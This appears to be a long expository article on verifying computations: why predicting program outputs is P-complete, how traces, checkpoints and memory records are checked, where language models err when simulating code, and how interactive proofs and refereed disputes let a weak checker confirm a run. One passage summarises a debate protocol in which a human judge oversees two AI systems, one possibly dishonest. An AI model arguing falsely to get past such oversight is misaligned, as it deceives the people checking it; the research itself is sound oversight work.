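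Inequalities can imitate gates. If u and v are each 0 or 1, the following conditions force w to equal u AND v:

w ≥ 0, w ≤ u, w ≤ v, w ≥ u + v − 1

The equation w + t = u can replace the inequality w ≤ u, but only if the new unknown t can't be negative. If t could be negative, some t would satisfy the equation for any values of w and u, so the equation would no longer enforce the gate.

The error doesn't affect the main theorems of either paper. Transformers without written reasoning probably can't solve large linear systems exactly, but proving this requires a stronger assumption than TC⁰ being smaller than P. Assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ would be enough.

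Predicting the intermediate steps of the usual program for solving linear equations is also harder than finding the solution. Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting removes one unknown at a time. At each stage it picks the row whose entry in the current column, called the pivot, is largest in absolute value. Vavasis showed that predicting whether a particular pivot is positive is P-complete. Determinants give a shortcut to the final solution, but there is probably no shortcut to the pivots.

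### A long chain and a large memory

A program can be hard to predict in low depth only if its run contains a long chain of dependent steps. A lot of work is not enough, since a million workers can square a million separate 300-digit numbers at once. The program must also have too many possible states to list in a table. `f` with a 300-digit modulus meets both conditions, as do `g`, the interpreter and Rule 110, where the whole row of cells is the memory.

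Merrill and colleagues' results on nonlinear recurrent networks show how much memory size matters. If the stored numbers take up a total number of bits proportional to log n, circuits of depth (log n)² can simulate the network. If they can take up polynomially many bits, some of these networks solve P-complete problems. The loop runs once per token in both cases, so the chain is equally long. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the paper gives log n as 16 to 20 and (log n)² as 256 to 400, so even the networks with little memory may need about 16 to 20 times the minimum depth.

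A program can have both a long chain and a large memory without being hard, as the linear loops show. Restricted access to memory can also make prediction easy. A program that checks whether several kinds of brackets match may have to remember thousands of open brackets, but it keeps them on a stack, where it can add or remove only the top item. Greenlaw and colleagues report that any polynomial-time program with logarithmic memory plus a stack is in NC.

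The same limits apply to straight-line code. If a long program reads its input bits and otherwise reuses only ten one-bit variables, it has 1,024 possible states after each line, and tables can predict it however long it is. As with `f` when m is small, this depends on how many values the memory can take during the run, not on how much space it occupies.

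## What does P-completeness rule out, and what does it leave possible?

Output prediction is P-complete, so if NC is smaller than P, no method with polylogarithmic depth and polynomially many workers can predict the output of every run. No one has proved that NC is smaller than P, and the evidence for it is indirect. Greenlaw and colleagues collected dozens of P-complete problems from many fields, and no one has found a method within those limits for any of them.

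*Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) notes that the standard parallel models differ in how processors access shared memory, but are equivalent up to polylogarithmic factors in time and polynomial factors in the number of processors. The choice of model does not affect which problems are in NC, because NC allows for both factors.

The conclusion concerns how depth grows with the length of the run, so it sets no limit for any single length. P-completeness alone also doesn't rule out smaller savings. For example, a method that predicted every T-step run in depth T^0.9 would take about 250,000 rounds for a million steps. Such a method could exist even if NC is smaller than P, but nobody knows one that works for all programs with polynomially many workers.

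Some P-complete problems do allow savings of this size, though only for an artificial reason. Suppose every description of a circuit with s gates must end with s² blank symbols. Evaluating these circuits is still P-complete, because a translator can easily print the blanks. But gate-by-gate evaluation now has a depth of at most about the square root of the question's length.

### Hard to parallelize, but not slow

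Despite the similar name, a P-hard problem can be quick to solve, whereas NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, have no known polynomial-time method. Evaluating a circuit is P-hard, but one processor can do it in time proportional to the circuit's size, so a laptop gets through a hundred million gates in seconds. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) describes a method by Nicholas Pippenger that is nearly as fast on a Turing machine with several tapes, taking about s (log s)² steps for s gates, even though such a machine can't jump straight to a distant gate.

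Anyone who can run a program can get its output in the time the program takes. P-completeness is evidence only against getting the output in far fewer parallel rounds. It leaves open whether a predictor could do less total work than the program.

### A program that does the opposite of its prediction

Hartmanis and Stearns's time hierarchy theorem implies that no single method can decide the outcome of all T-step runs in substantially fewer than T steps. This limit on total work does not depend on any unproved assumption.

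The proof turns the predictor against itself. Suppose that `predict(program, args, limit)` always says correctly whether a program returns True within a given number of steps. Then someone can write this:

```python
def contrary(source, limit):
    return not predict(source, (source, limit), limit)
```

Suppose we call `contrary` with its own source code, including the code of `predict`, and a limit of 1,000,000. It runs `predict` to find out whether this same call will return True within a million steps, then returns the opposite. If `predict` finishes after 900,000 steps, `contrary` has time to return within the limit, so the prediction is wrong whether it was True or False.

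To be right, `predict` has to take nearly a million steps or more, so that `contrary` misses the limit. `predict` can then correctly answer False, because `contrary` returns True too late. The same argument works for any limit much larger than the few steps needed to set up the question.

This assumes that the predictor runs on the same kind of machine as the programs. A better machine gives it a small advantage. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) cites the standard result that a two-tape Turing machine can simulate t steps of a machine with any number of tapes in about t log t steps. If the programs have two tapes and the predictor has twenty, `contrary` has to use a slower, two-tape copy of the predictor. The proof then shows only that the predictor needs about T / log T steps, or 50,000 for a million-step run, ignoring constant factors.

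Using many workers doesn't get around the limit, because `contrary` can do their work one after another. A predictor with a thousand workers must still do roughly T operations in total, but the argument doesn't determine how many rounds those operations take.

The theorem also allows shortcuts for particular programs, such as the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n. Even `contrary` has one, since a second predictor could recognize it and immediately answer False, which is correct at every limit. But the same construction would produce another `contrary` program for the second predictor.

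The theorem adds little for straight-line code, because reading the program takes about as long as running it. It matters for programs with loops, which can be short but run for a very long time.

### Less depth at an exponential cost in size

The limit on depth applies only to methods of polynomial size; shallower circuits are possible with exponentially many gates. A circuit with n input bits has 2^n possible inputs, so a table can list the output for each one, and a lookup takes depth of about n. For a circuit with a thousand inputs and a million gates, the table could reduce the depth from nearly a million to about a thousand, but it would have 2^1000 entries.

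According to Williams, Paterson and Valiant showed in 1976 that any circuit of size s, regardless of its number of inputs, has an equivalent circuit with depth of order s / log s.

Their method cuts the circuit into an earlier and a later half and counts the wires between them. If few wires cross the cut, it follows Spira's method for formulas and makes one version of the later half for each possible combination of values on those wires. If many wires cross, it evaluates the two halves one after the other. This also helps because the crossing wires belong to neither half, so the halves together have fewer wires than the whole circuit. It then cuts each half in the same way.

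For a million gates, the depth falls from as much as a million to on the order of 50,000. But each wire that crosses into the later half doubles the number of versions of that half, and a circuit of depth 50,000 can have up to about 2^50,000 gates.

### Less memory than the program uses

The memory needed can be reduced much further. A program that runs for t steps can fill about t memory cells, and the obvious way to predict its output is to track them all. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed in 1975 that about t / log t cells are enough for a Turing machine with several tapes. Fifty years later, Williams reduced this to about the square root of t log t. If we ignore constant factors, predicting the result of a trillion steps takes a trillion cells with the obvious method, 25 billion with the 1975 method and about 6 million with Williams's.

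Williams divides the run into blocks of b steps. During one block, each tape head can reach only a short stretch of tape. The machine's state after the previous block and the contents that earlier blocks left on those stretches are therefore enough to simulate the block. Each block thus depends on only a few earlier ones. Following these dependencies back from the last block gives a tree with up to t/b levels, in which the same block can appear many times.

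The obvious way to evaluate this tree stores about b bits at each of the t/b levels, which adds up to t again. A 2024 algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz reuses the same memory at every level without clearing it first. It adds multiples of each new value to what is already there, with the multiples chosen so that the old contents cancel out of the final result. Each level then needs only about log b bits of its own. The total is about b + (t/b) log b, and setting b to the square root of t log t makes the two terms about equal.

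This also works for circuits, because a Turing machine can evaluate them with Pippenger's method, but this extra step makes the bound slightly worse. Shalunov works on the circuit directly and gets a space bound of the square root of s log s for a circuit of size s. He puts the gates in order and cuts the list into blocks. A block might take inputs from many earlier blocks, and the tree would then take too much space to evaluate. He therefore adds chains of gates that copy values forward from block to block. Each block then reads from only two others, the previous block and the end of its chain.

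For a million gates, this comes to about 4,500 bits of working memory. That doesn't include the circuit's description, which takes tens of millions of bits and which the checker must be able to read repeatedly.

Williams's simulation takes time exponential in the square root of t log t, according to *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026). If we again ignore constant factors, predicting a run of 1,000 steps would take about 2^100 steps and reduce the memory from 1,000 cells to 100. One reason the simulation is so slow is that the Cook–Mertz algorithm replaces each block's function with a polynomial that takes time exponential in b to evaluate.

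Faster tree evaluation doesn't solve this problem. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses slightly more memory but runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree problem. However, the tree problem for a t-step run is itself exponentially large.

A checker with little memory can therefore predict far more than theorists once thought possible, but the method is too slow for any real checker to use. Many programs don't need it. The function `f` with its 300-digit modulus uses a few thousand bits of memory however long its list is, so a checker can rerun it in the same space. The method's memory savings matter for programs that keep filling new memory as they run.

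These results may also not cover ordinary programs, because they can jump to any memory address. Williams can extend his method to them only if the addresses are easy to calculate in advance, as they are in straight-line code. Henzinger and colleagues report that a 2026 OpenAI manuscript reduces the memory needed for t steps of a program with arbitrary jumps to about t^0.8 times a power of log t. For a trillion steps, t^0.8 is about 4 billion.

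Using less memory doesn't yet give a shallower circuit. The method of simulating both halves of a run at once, described earlier for programs with little memory, gives a depth of about m² for a program that uses m bits. If m is the square root of t log t, the depth is about t log t, which is more than the t steps of the original run. But Williams notes that a memory bound of t^(0.5 − ε), for some fixed ε above zero, would give a depth of t^(1 − 2ε), again with exponentially many gates. For example, memory of t^0.4 would give a depth of t^0.8, much lower than Paterson and Valiant's bound.

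Williams's result also shows the risk of relying on unproved assumptions. He writes that it seems to have been a common belief for decades that t steps could not be simulated in t^(1 − ε) memory, and other researchers had proved theorems that assumed this. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be made true, may also be false. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic posted algorithms in October 2026 that would refute it if correct. He cautions that the Anthropic preprint is not refereed and that, as far as he knows, no person has checked its proofs. Neither development gives a shallow way to evaluate circuits, so the case for NC being smaller than P is no weaker than before. That case still rests on nobody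 having found such a method.

### Worst cases and exact answers

The limits on depth and total work both concern the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even if a problem is inherently serial in general, a parallel algorithm may handle most of the instances that arise in practice. `contrary` was written for a proof and isn't a typical program, so the amount of serial computation in typical programs has to be measured separately.

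Both limits also concern exact answers, and an approximate answer can be much easier to get. One example is linear programming with only non-negative numbers, such as choosing how much of each product to make from limited supplies. Trevisan and Xhafa showed that finding the exact optimum is P-complete, but Luby and Nisan had shown in 1993 that a parallel method can get within any fixed percentage of it in polylogarithmic depth. For general linear programs, however, Serna proved in 1991 that even approximating the optimum is P-complete.

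If a program outputs only True or False, a prediction can't be nearly right, but neither limit rules out a predictor that is right on most inputs.

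## Is checking a full execution trace as hard as predicting the output?

Checking a full trace is easier: predicting a run's output is P-complete, but a constant-depth circuit can check a complete trace of the same run. The trace contains every intermediate result, so the checker can test all the steps in parallel.

A checker tests whether the trace starts with the actual program and input, whether each statement is the one the program would run next, whether each set of values follows from the previous set, and whether the trace ends with the claimed output. If every test passes, the output is right.

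### One test per step

Here is a claimed trace of the function `f` from earlier, called as `f([3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4], 11)`. Each step squares s, adds x and takes the remainder after dividing by 11.

| Step | x | s before | s² + x | Claimed new s | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | passes |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 21 | 10 | passes |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 102 | 4 | fails |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 23 | 1 | passes |
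| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | passes |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | passes |

Step 3 is false, because 102 leaves a remainder of 3. In the real run, s is 3, 5, 4 and 9 after steps 3 to 6, so the last four values in the claimed trace are all wrong. But steps 4 to 6 follow correctly from the wrong value, so only checking step 3 reveals the error.

Six workers can do the six tests at once, and one six-input AND gate combines the results. Checking a million steps would require a million workers, but still only one round of tests.

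At least one test fails whenever the output is wrong, but a test can also fail when the output is correct. Suppose the claimed values of s after the six steps are 4, 10, 8, 5, 4 and 9. Step 3 is false again, since it should give 3. But 8² and 3² both leave a remainder of 9, so the error doesn't affect the later steps, and the output, 9, is correct.

The kind of circuit a single test needs depends on the instructions. AC0 circuits can copy and compare values, add two long numbers and look up the program line that a trace refers to. If the program does nothing more complicated, the whole check is in AC0. Multiplying long numbers needs TC0, and supplying the product doesn't help. Buss showed in 1992 that checking a given product is as hard as counting the ones in a string, which AC0 circuits can't do. A trace of `f` with a 300-digit modulus therefore needs a TC0 check, unless it also records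 the additions that make up each multiplication.

Real processors show a similar difference between running and checking. *SNARKs for C*, by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, describes a system for proving that a C program ran correctly. The paper notes that a processor devotes much of its circuitry to getting values in time, for example by caching data and guessing which way a branch will go. A trace checker needs none of this, because the trace already contains the result of every load from memory and the direction of every branch. The system turns a run of T steps into a checking circuit with about T log T gates. Earlier tools for translating programs into circuits needed about T² gates in the worst case, as the table construction for CVP does. For 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 gates instead of a million.

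The claim that prediction needs more depth than checking usually depends on the unproven assumption that NC is smaller than P. For parity, though, the gap is proven. AC0 circuits can't compute parity, but they can check a trace that gives the running parity after each bit, because each test involves only the old parity, the new bit and the new parity.

This also explains a more general fact that Krebs, Limaye and colleagues (2013) mention in *Small Depth Proof Systems*. AC0 circuits can check proofs for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time program can check. Whoever supplies a proof can attach a complete trace of the program that checks it, broken down into simple instructions, so the circuit only has to check the trace.

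### Values read from memory

Each step of `f` uses only the previous s and one input. Other programs may read a value they stored a million steps earlier, so comparing neighbouring steps isn't enough. Listing the whole memory at every step would make the trace enormous, but recording the address and value of each read and write is enough. Ben-Sasson and colleagues therefore check memory separately from the rest of each step.

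A read of value v at address a is right if some earlier write put v there and no write to a came between. The initial contents of memory count as writes at time 0. For a read at time t, the test is:

```
OR over all earlier times u:
    (step u writes v to a)
    AND (no step between u and t writes to a)
```

The condition on the steps between u and t is itself an AND with many inputs. Comparing two addresses also takes constant depth, so the whole test is in AC0. But it uses a lot of gates, because with 1,000 memory accesses there are about 166 million ways to choose an earlier step, a later step and one between them.

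Sorting the accesses by address, and then by time, takes much less work. Here are six of them in sorted order:

| Address | Time | Access | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | write 7 | |
| 3 | 3 | read 7 | passes |
| 3 | 4 | write 9 | |
| 3 | 6 | read 7 | fails |
| 8 | 2 | write 5 | |
| 8 | 5 | read 5 | passes |

The read at time 6 returned an outdated value. After sorting, the checker can detect this by comparing the read with the row above it. The mathematics paper *Pimp my fixpoint* (2026) uses this method in its simulation of a random-access machine on a grid of processors. Once the records are sorted, neighbouring processors compare them in constant time.

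AC0 circuits can't sort, but whoever supplies the trace can also supply the sorted list, along with each record's position in the original. The checker then only has to confirm that the list is in order and contains exactly the original records.

*Two Shuffles Make a RAM* (Yang and Heath, 2024) gives a check that takes less computation and avoids comparing addresses. Every access takes the current record for an address out of memory and puts a new one back, even if the value hasn't changed. A final pass takes out whatever is left. The checker confirms that the records taken out are a rearrangement of the records put in, and that each was put in before it was taken out. The first access to an address can only take out the initial record, because no other exists yet. The second can't take out the same record, so it must take the one that the first access left. The same reasoning applies to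 every later access, so each read gets the latest value.

To test whether one list is a rearrangement of another, the checker treats the entries of each list as the roots of a polynomial and compares the two polynomials at a random point. If the lists differ, the chance that the polynomials still match at that point is about one in a trillion for a million entries and a number system with 2^60 elements. The full memory check takes four inputs and six multiplications per access, compared with a total of 27 in an earlier design.

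### Checkpoints and summaries

Few records of real runs are complete. A log may contain only checkpoints, which are recorded states of the program at chosen points. If there is a checkpoint every k steps, the checker has to simulate the k steps in each gap and compare the result with the next checkpoint. It can do this for all the gaps at once, so the depth is about k. The total work stays at about T, the length of the run. For a million steps:

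| Steps between checkpoints | Gaps | Depth | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the gaps between checkpoints have a fixed length, the depth stays constant however long the run is. If the gaps grow as any fixed power of T, even T^0.1, checking is P-complete again. A translator can fit a hard computation into the first gap, then have the program erase everything except the output bit before the next checkpoint and do nothing for the rest of the run. The translator can write all the later checkpoints without computing the answer, by setting the output bit to 1 in each of them. The record is then genuine only if the computation really outputs 1.

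In the last row of the table, the checker has only the claimed final output. This is the bounded simulation problem, so checking the claim is as hard as predicting the output.

Summaries of loops often leave the checker in this position. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, use a loop that does the following, here with different variable names:

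```python
def count(text):
    zeros, ones, total = 0, 0, 0
    for ch in text:
        if ch == '0':
            zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
        else:
            zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
        total += ones
    return total
```

If the text is "01" repeated 501 times, the loop runs 1,002 times. A reviewer might summarize the run as "after the loop, total is 251,502". This is correct but leaves out the steps that led to the total, so a checker has to run the loop or find a shortcut to confirm it.

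Chen and colleagues also give a checkpoint halfway through the loop. After 501 iterations, `total` is 63,250 and `ones` is 500. Two workers could then check half the loop each, but the checkpoint leaves out `zeros`, which the next iteration needs. A checker can work out that `zeros` is 1 by noticing that `zeros` and `ones` always add up to the number of characters read so far. In general, a checkpoint has to include every value that later steps use, which can be a large part of the program's memory.

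This loop has shortcuts. Its updates are linear, so combining their matrices in pairs gives the total for any text of this length in about ten rounds. For this particular text, the total is 501 × 502. But a checker has to study the code to find these shortcuts, and nobody knows one for a loop like `f` with a large modulus.

### What a complete trace saves

A complete trace reduces the depth of checking but not the total work, because a false step could be anywhere. The lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (Harsha and Charikar, 2009) make the same point about a claimed solution to a logical formula. The solution may satisfy every condition except the last one the checker tests, so the checker may have to read all of it.

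Spot checks are weak for the same reason. If one step in a million-step trace is false, testing 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a 50% chance requires testing half the trace. A checker can avoid reading the whole trace only if whoever ran the program provides a different kind of proof, designed so that a few checks expose an error.

Traces can also be very large. A processor that executes a billion instructions per second would produce 16 gigabytes of trace per second at 16 bytes per instruction. With one processor, there is no reason to expect that reading and testing the whole trace will be faster than running the program again.

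The checker doesn't need to set up the program's environment, because the trace records the values the program received from it. However, the checker can't tell whether those values are genuine. If the trace includes a reply from a server, the checker can test only whether the program handled that reply correctly.

A library call can also run thousands of steps from one line of code, and the trace is complete only if it includes them. If the trace gives only the call and its result, the checker has to work out the result itself.

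A genuine trace shows what the program did, but not whether that was correct. For example, `f` fails as a checksum because it returns 1 for both [3, 7] and [7, 3], yet the traces of both calls pass every test. Someone comparing the two traces can find the fault, but only if they know what `f` was supposed to do.

### Errors in traces that language models write

When language models predict a program's output, they often write reasoning that resembles a trace. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to convert "hi" to capitals and add an exclamation mark. In its trace, the text was still "hi" after the conversion, and its final answer was "hi!" instead of "HI!". As in the trace of `f`, the last step followed from the earlier mistake.

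*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detail. It tested four reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) on 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each, for a total of 20,496 predictions. Five inputs per program were ordinary, five were edge cases such as empty lists or very large numbers, and two were invalid. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input.

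The researchers then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers to find the first statement where it departed from the real run. For valid inputs, just over half of the failures began at a basic statement, such as an assignment or a sum. They also sorted the failures by cause into nine categories. Nearly half of about 1,400 classified failures were computation errors, which include errors in arithmetic, counting and converting between number types. Indexing errors accounted for about 9%, and errors in following branches and loops for about 6%.

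In one case, Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 and used the result in later terms. Checking that line alone with a calculator would have revealed the error. In another, the model reached the right text, "aaayyyaba", but reported it as "aaayyyaab". Such misreported outputs made up about 8% of the failures, and a checker can catch them by comparing the answer with the end of the trace.

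Other failures are harder to catch because the written reasoning isn't a complete trace. In another 8% or so, the model skipped statements, so there was no written step to test. A checker could reject any trace with gaps, and some graders have to fill in structured templates that make missing steps easier to see. Library calls also caused errors. For example, Claude couldn't correctly evaluate the hash function MD5 in one program. A checker would have to compute the hash itself or have a trace of the steps inside the function.

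Complicated branching doesn't seem to explain most of these failures. Abdollahi and colleagues found that cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, averaged 2.78 for tasks with reasoning failures and 4.10 for tasks without them. *CodeReasoner* (2025) found that small models usually understood the code but made mistakes when simulating its execution, which is where 47 of the 50 failures it examined occurred. In one failure, a model wrongly assumed that "biec" contained the letter "a", entered a loop that the program would have skipped, and answered "boic".

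Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from computation errors. They ran the miscalculated expression in Python, then gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the right value, and asked it to continue. This reduced errors from 439 to 181. In the remaining cases, some models failed to use the supplied value properly or made new mistakes later. The researchers had already located each error by hand, so the experiment doesn't measure how well models find mistakes.

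The study examined reasoning only when the model gave a wrong output or failed to recognize an invalid input, so it doesn't show how often a correct answer follows from a false trace, as in the example where 8 replaced 3 and the output was still 9.

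## Can a weak checker confirm a long run by questioning whoever ran it?

A checker without the resources to run a program or read its complete trace can still confirm the output by questioning whoever ran it, whom theorists call the prover. The prover may lie, so the checker needs questions that are likely to expose a false claim.

### Two provers who disagree

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011), a client sends the same program to several servers. At least one is honest, but the client doesn't know which. If all the servers return the same output, the client accepts it, because the honest server returned it. If two outputs differ, the client looks for a step where the two runs diverge.

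Suppose Alice and Bob both claim to have run `f([3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6, 2], 11)`. Alice reports 3 and Bob reports 7. Their traces give these values of s:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The checker doesn't see this table. It first asks both for the value after step 4, and they disagree, so it turns to the first half. They agree on 10 after step 2 but disagree after step 3. The checker does step 3 itself: 10² + 2 is 102, which leaves a remainder of 3, so Bob is wrong.

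Each question halves the disputed stretch, so a run of 2^20 (1,048,576) steps takes 20 rounds of questions, after which the checker executes one step. The stretch always begins with a state that both provers accept and ends with one they dispute, so it must contain a step that one of them got wrong. The method works no matter how serial the program is, because the provers have already run the steps.

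*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes a version that splits the run into more than two pieces each round, so it needs fewer rounds. With 32 pieces, a million steps take four rounds, but each answer has to cover about 32 states instead of one.

### Hashes that fix a prover's story

The state of `f` is one small number, but other programs may have gigabytes of memory, which is too much to send in every round. The provers send hashes instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. With such a function, a prover that has sent the hash of one state can't later produce a different state that matches it.

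Each prover can commit to its whole trace with a Merkle tree. It hashes the state after every step, then keeps hashing neighbouring pairs of hashes together until only one hash, the root, remains. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) builds such a tree over the table of a Turing machine's run, the same kind of table that Ladner's proof turns into a circuit.

Both provers send their roots before the questions start. If the roots differ, the checker asks each prover for the two hashes just below its root and confirms that they produce that root. If the provers' left-hand hashes differ, the checker goes left. If they match, everything beneath them is identical, so the difference is on the right. For 2^20 steps, 20 rounds of this lead to the first state on which the provers disagree, and each prover sends 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. To switch to different states after sending its root, a prover would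 have to find a hash collision.

In a dispute between two provers, the liar loses even without a commitment to the whole trace, as long as each hash ties the liar to one state. Committing to the whole trace matters when anyone can join the dispute. *Dave* (2024), a protocol for settling disputes on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), must handle saboteurs who post the correct output and then lose the argument on purpose. If they must commit to the entire correct history, they can't give false answers about it later.

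The checker still has to execute the disputed step, which might read any address in a huge memory. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) builds a Merkle tree over the words of memory and uses its root as the hash of the state. For each word the step reads, the prover supplies the word and the hashes needed to recompute the root. For a memory of 2^30 words, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. If the step changes the word, the checker recomputes the root from the new word and the same 30 hashes, then compares it with the next hash each prover claimed.

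### What the provers pay

Committing to every state in advance takes a lot of computation. Changing one word in that memory means computing 30 new hashes, though the step itself may be a single addition. *Dave* calls such commitments impractical unless a step takes about as much computation as updating the hash.

Provers can avoid most of this work by hashing states only when the checker asks for them, as *Specular* (2022) describes. If they agree, they do no extra computing. In a dispute, a prover can go back to the last agreed state and run forward to the next midpoint. It repeats half of the run, then a quarter, then an eighth, which adds up to less than one more full run.

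Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers. Programs need some preparation, because two honest runs must produce identical traces. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, note that even system calls that allocate memory must behave deterministically.

One honest server is enough even if nine others lie, because it wins every dispute. But Woodcock and colleagues point out that cloud servers often share hardware and software, so their failures may not be independent. If a shared bug makes every server return the same wrong output, the checker accepts it without questioning any of them.

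*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a version of this method for AI systems. Two AI systems argue over a task whose steps can include human judgments. One writes out the steps, the other points to a step it considers false, and the judge examines only that step. A person answers only a fixed number of questions, however long the task is. The honest system's work stays polynomial in the length of the task, even if its opponent can compute for exponentially longer. The method relies on people judging single steps well. If their judgments vary, the guarantee also requires that small shifts in those judgments can't change the result much.

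### One prover and random questions

With only one prover, nobody can contradict a lie, and a checker that follows a single random path back through a circuit can easily miss it. Suppose the checker asks for the values of the two gates that feed the output gate, picks one at random, asks about that gate's inputs, and continues until it reaches the input bits, which it knows. If the claimed output is false, at least one of the first two values must be false, but the checker may pick the other one. It runs the same risk at each later stage. After ten random choices, the chance that it is still following a false value can be as low as one in 1,024.

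Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, solve this by asking about a whole layer of gates at once. They treat the layer's gate values as the values of a low-degree polynomial at certain points, over a finite number system. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, so even one false gate value makes the polynomial wrong at almost every point, and checking a single random point tests the whole layer.

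The checker can't calculate the polynomial for a middle layer without evaluating the circuit. Instead, it provisionally accepts the prover's value for the polynomial at one point, then makes the prover justify that value from the layer before. The value is a weighted sum over the gates in the layer and all pairs of gates that might feed them. With a thousand gates in each layer, that sum has a billion terms, nearly all of them zero.

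The sum-check protocol lets the checker confirm such a sum without adding it up. As a small example, take this polynomial, with arithmetic modulo 1,009:

q(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y

The prover claims that the values of q add up to 9 when x and y are each 0 or 1. They do, because the four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6.

1. The prover adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, which gives the line 7x + 1. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
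2. The checker picks a random x, say 3. The line gives 22 there, so the prover now has to show that q(3, 0) + q(3, 1) = 22.
3. The prover sends q with x = 3, which is 10y + 6. The checker confirms that 6 + 16 = 22 and picks a random y, say 7. The line gives 76.
4. The checker calculates q(3, 7) itself and also gets 76.

Suppose the prover had claimed 18 instead. It would have to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18, such as 6x + 6. That line meets the true one only at x = 5, so if the checker picked any other number, the prover would have to defend another false claim in the next round. With x = 3, it would have to defend 24, when the true value is 22. If the prover knew that the checker would pick 5, it could get away with the lie. Each random number must therefore be unpredictable until the prover has sent its message, as *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) stresses.

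Each round settles one variable, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of about a billion terms. The chance that the checker misses a lie is at most the total of the degrees across all rounds, divided by the size of the number system. With 30 rounds of degree 2 and a prime near 2^61, this bound is about 3 in 10^17.

At the end of a layer's sum-check, the checker needs the value of the previous layer's polynomial at two points, because each gate has two inputs. If it checked the claims about them separately, the number of claims would double at every layer. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a short extra exchange that merges the two claims into one. The checker then repeats the process layer by layer until it reaches the input, where it can calculate the polynomial itself.

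### Why shallow circuits are cheaper to confirm

Every layer needs its own sum-check. If a million gates form 20 layers of 50,000, each sum-check takes about 48 rounds, so the total is fewer than 1,000 rounds plus the merging. If the same gates form a chain nearly a million layers deep, the checker needs nearly a million sum-checks and would do better to evaluate the circuit directly.

For a circuit with n input bits, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the checker's time by n times a polynomial in the circuit's depth and the logarithm of its size. For problems in NC, this is only slightly more than the time needed to read the input. P-complete problems have no known shallow circuits, so they lack this guarantee. The protocol still lets a checker with logarithmic memory confirm the answer to any problem in P, though the checker may need polynomial time.

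The checker must also know which gates feed which, but it has no time to read the whole circuit. If a program with logarithmic memory can print the circuit, the prover supplies the wiring facts the checker needs and proves them with the same kind of protocol. For an arbitrary circuit, the checker has to read the whole circuit beforehand and keep a short summary. It can use that summary for only one conversation, because reusing it would give a dishonest prover an advantage.

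The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and it requires no assumption about hash functions. An honest prover needs only polynomial time, whereas provers in earlier interactive proofs of this kind needed more, even for easy problems. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) gives a single-round protocol for shallow circuits when the checker has two provers and one is honest.

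Language-model agents can already act as provers in some multi-round proofs. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 40 such tasks and used code to check every answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, convinced the checker on an average of 21 tasks over three runs. According to one analysis of its attempts, it had found the right method in eight of the tasks it failed, so knowing how to prove an answer wasn't always enough to complete the proof.

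### Written proofs that the checker samples

Spot checks of an ordinary trace usually miss a single false step. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) have the prover turn the trace into a colouring of a network, where neighbouring colours must obey fixed rules, and then encode the colouring with low-degree polynomials. The encoding spreads any error over much of the resulting proof, so the checker can find it by reading a few random places.

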